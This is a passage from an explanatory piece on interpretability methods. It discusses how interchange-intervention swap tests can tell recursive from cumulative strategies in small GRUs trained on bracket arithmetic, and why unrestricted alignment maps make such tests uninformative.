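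The problem gets worse as researchers have more freedom in choosing where a variable is stored. When Grant and colleagues gave items and responses the same symbol, none of the programs they tried fitted the GRUs well under a rotation. When they allowed any invertible linear map, the program with a single count and the one with two separate counts both passed more than 95% of swaps. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear map can convert between the programs. The extra freedom did not make every program fit, since another still reached only 72.2% and 89.4% on the two versions of the task.

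The two arithmetic strategies should be easier to tell apart than the two counting programs, because no fixed linear map can turn bracket values into a running total. The exception is a signed stack, whose entries add up to the total. A network with a signed stack could pass swap tests for both the entries and the total.

The test is uninformative if the map is unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that flexible non-linear maps can make interchange interventions succeed more than 80% of the time, even on untrained networks with random weights. In the arithmetic task, for example, any accurate network that has read `( 5 - ( ( 6 - 3` will answer -5 if the rest is `) + 7 ) )`. A flexible enough map could carry out "raise the bracket value from -1 to 3" by replacing the whole hidden state with the one the network reaches after reading that beginning. A cumulative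 network would then answer -5 and appear recursive only because the map had replaced its state. A linear map is much less able to do this but, like a linear decoder, it can miss non-linear codes.

Researchers can check an intervention test by trying it on networks whose strategy is known. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents a training method that could produce such networks. It adds interchange interventions to training, so that a network learns to respond to swapped activations as a chosen algorithm would. A researcher could train some GRUs this way to follow the recursive strategy and others to follow the cumulative one, then check whether the edits to the running total, bracket value and mode correctly show which strategy each network uses.

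This would also provide the recursive GRU that the group lacked when it compared errors and decoding scores. If 15 units turned out to be too few to train one, the network's size alone might explain why the group found no recursive solution.
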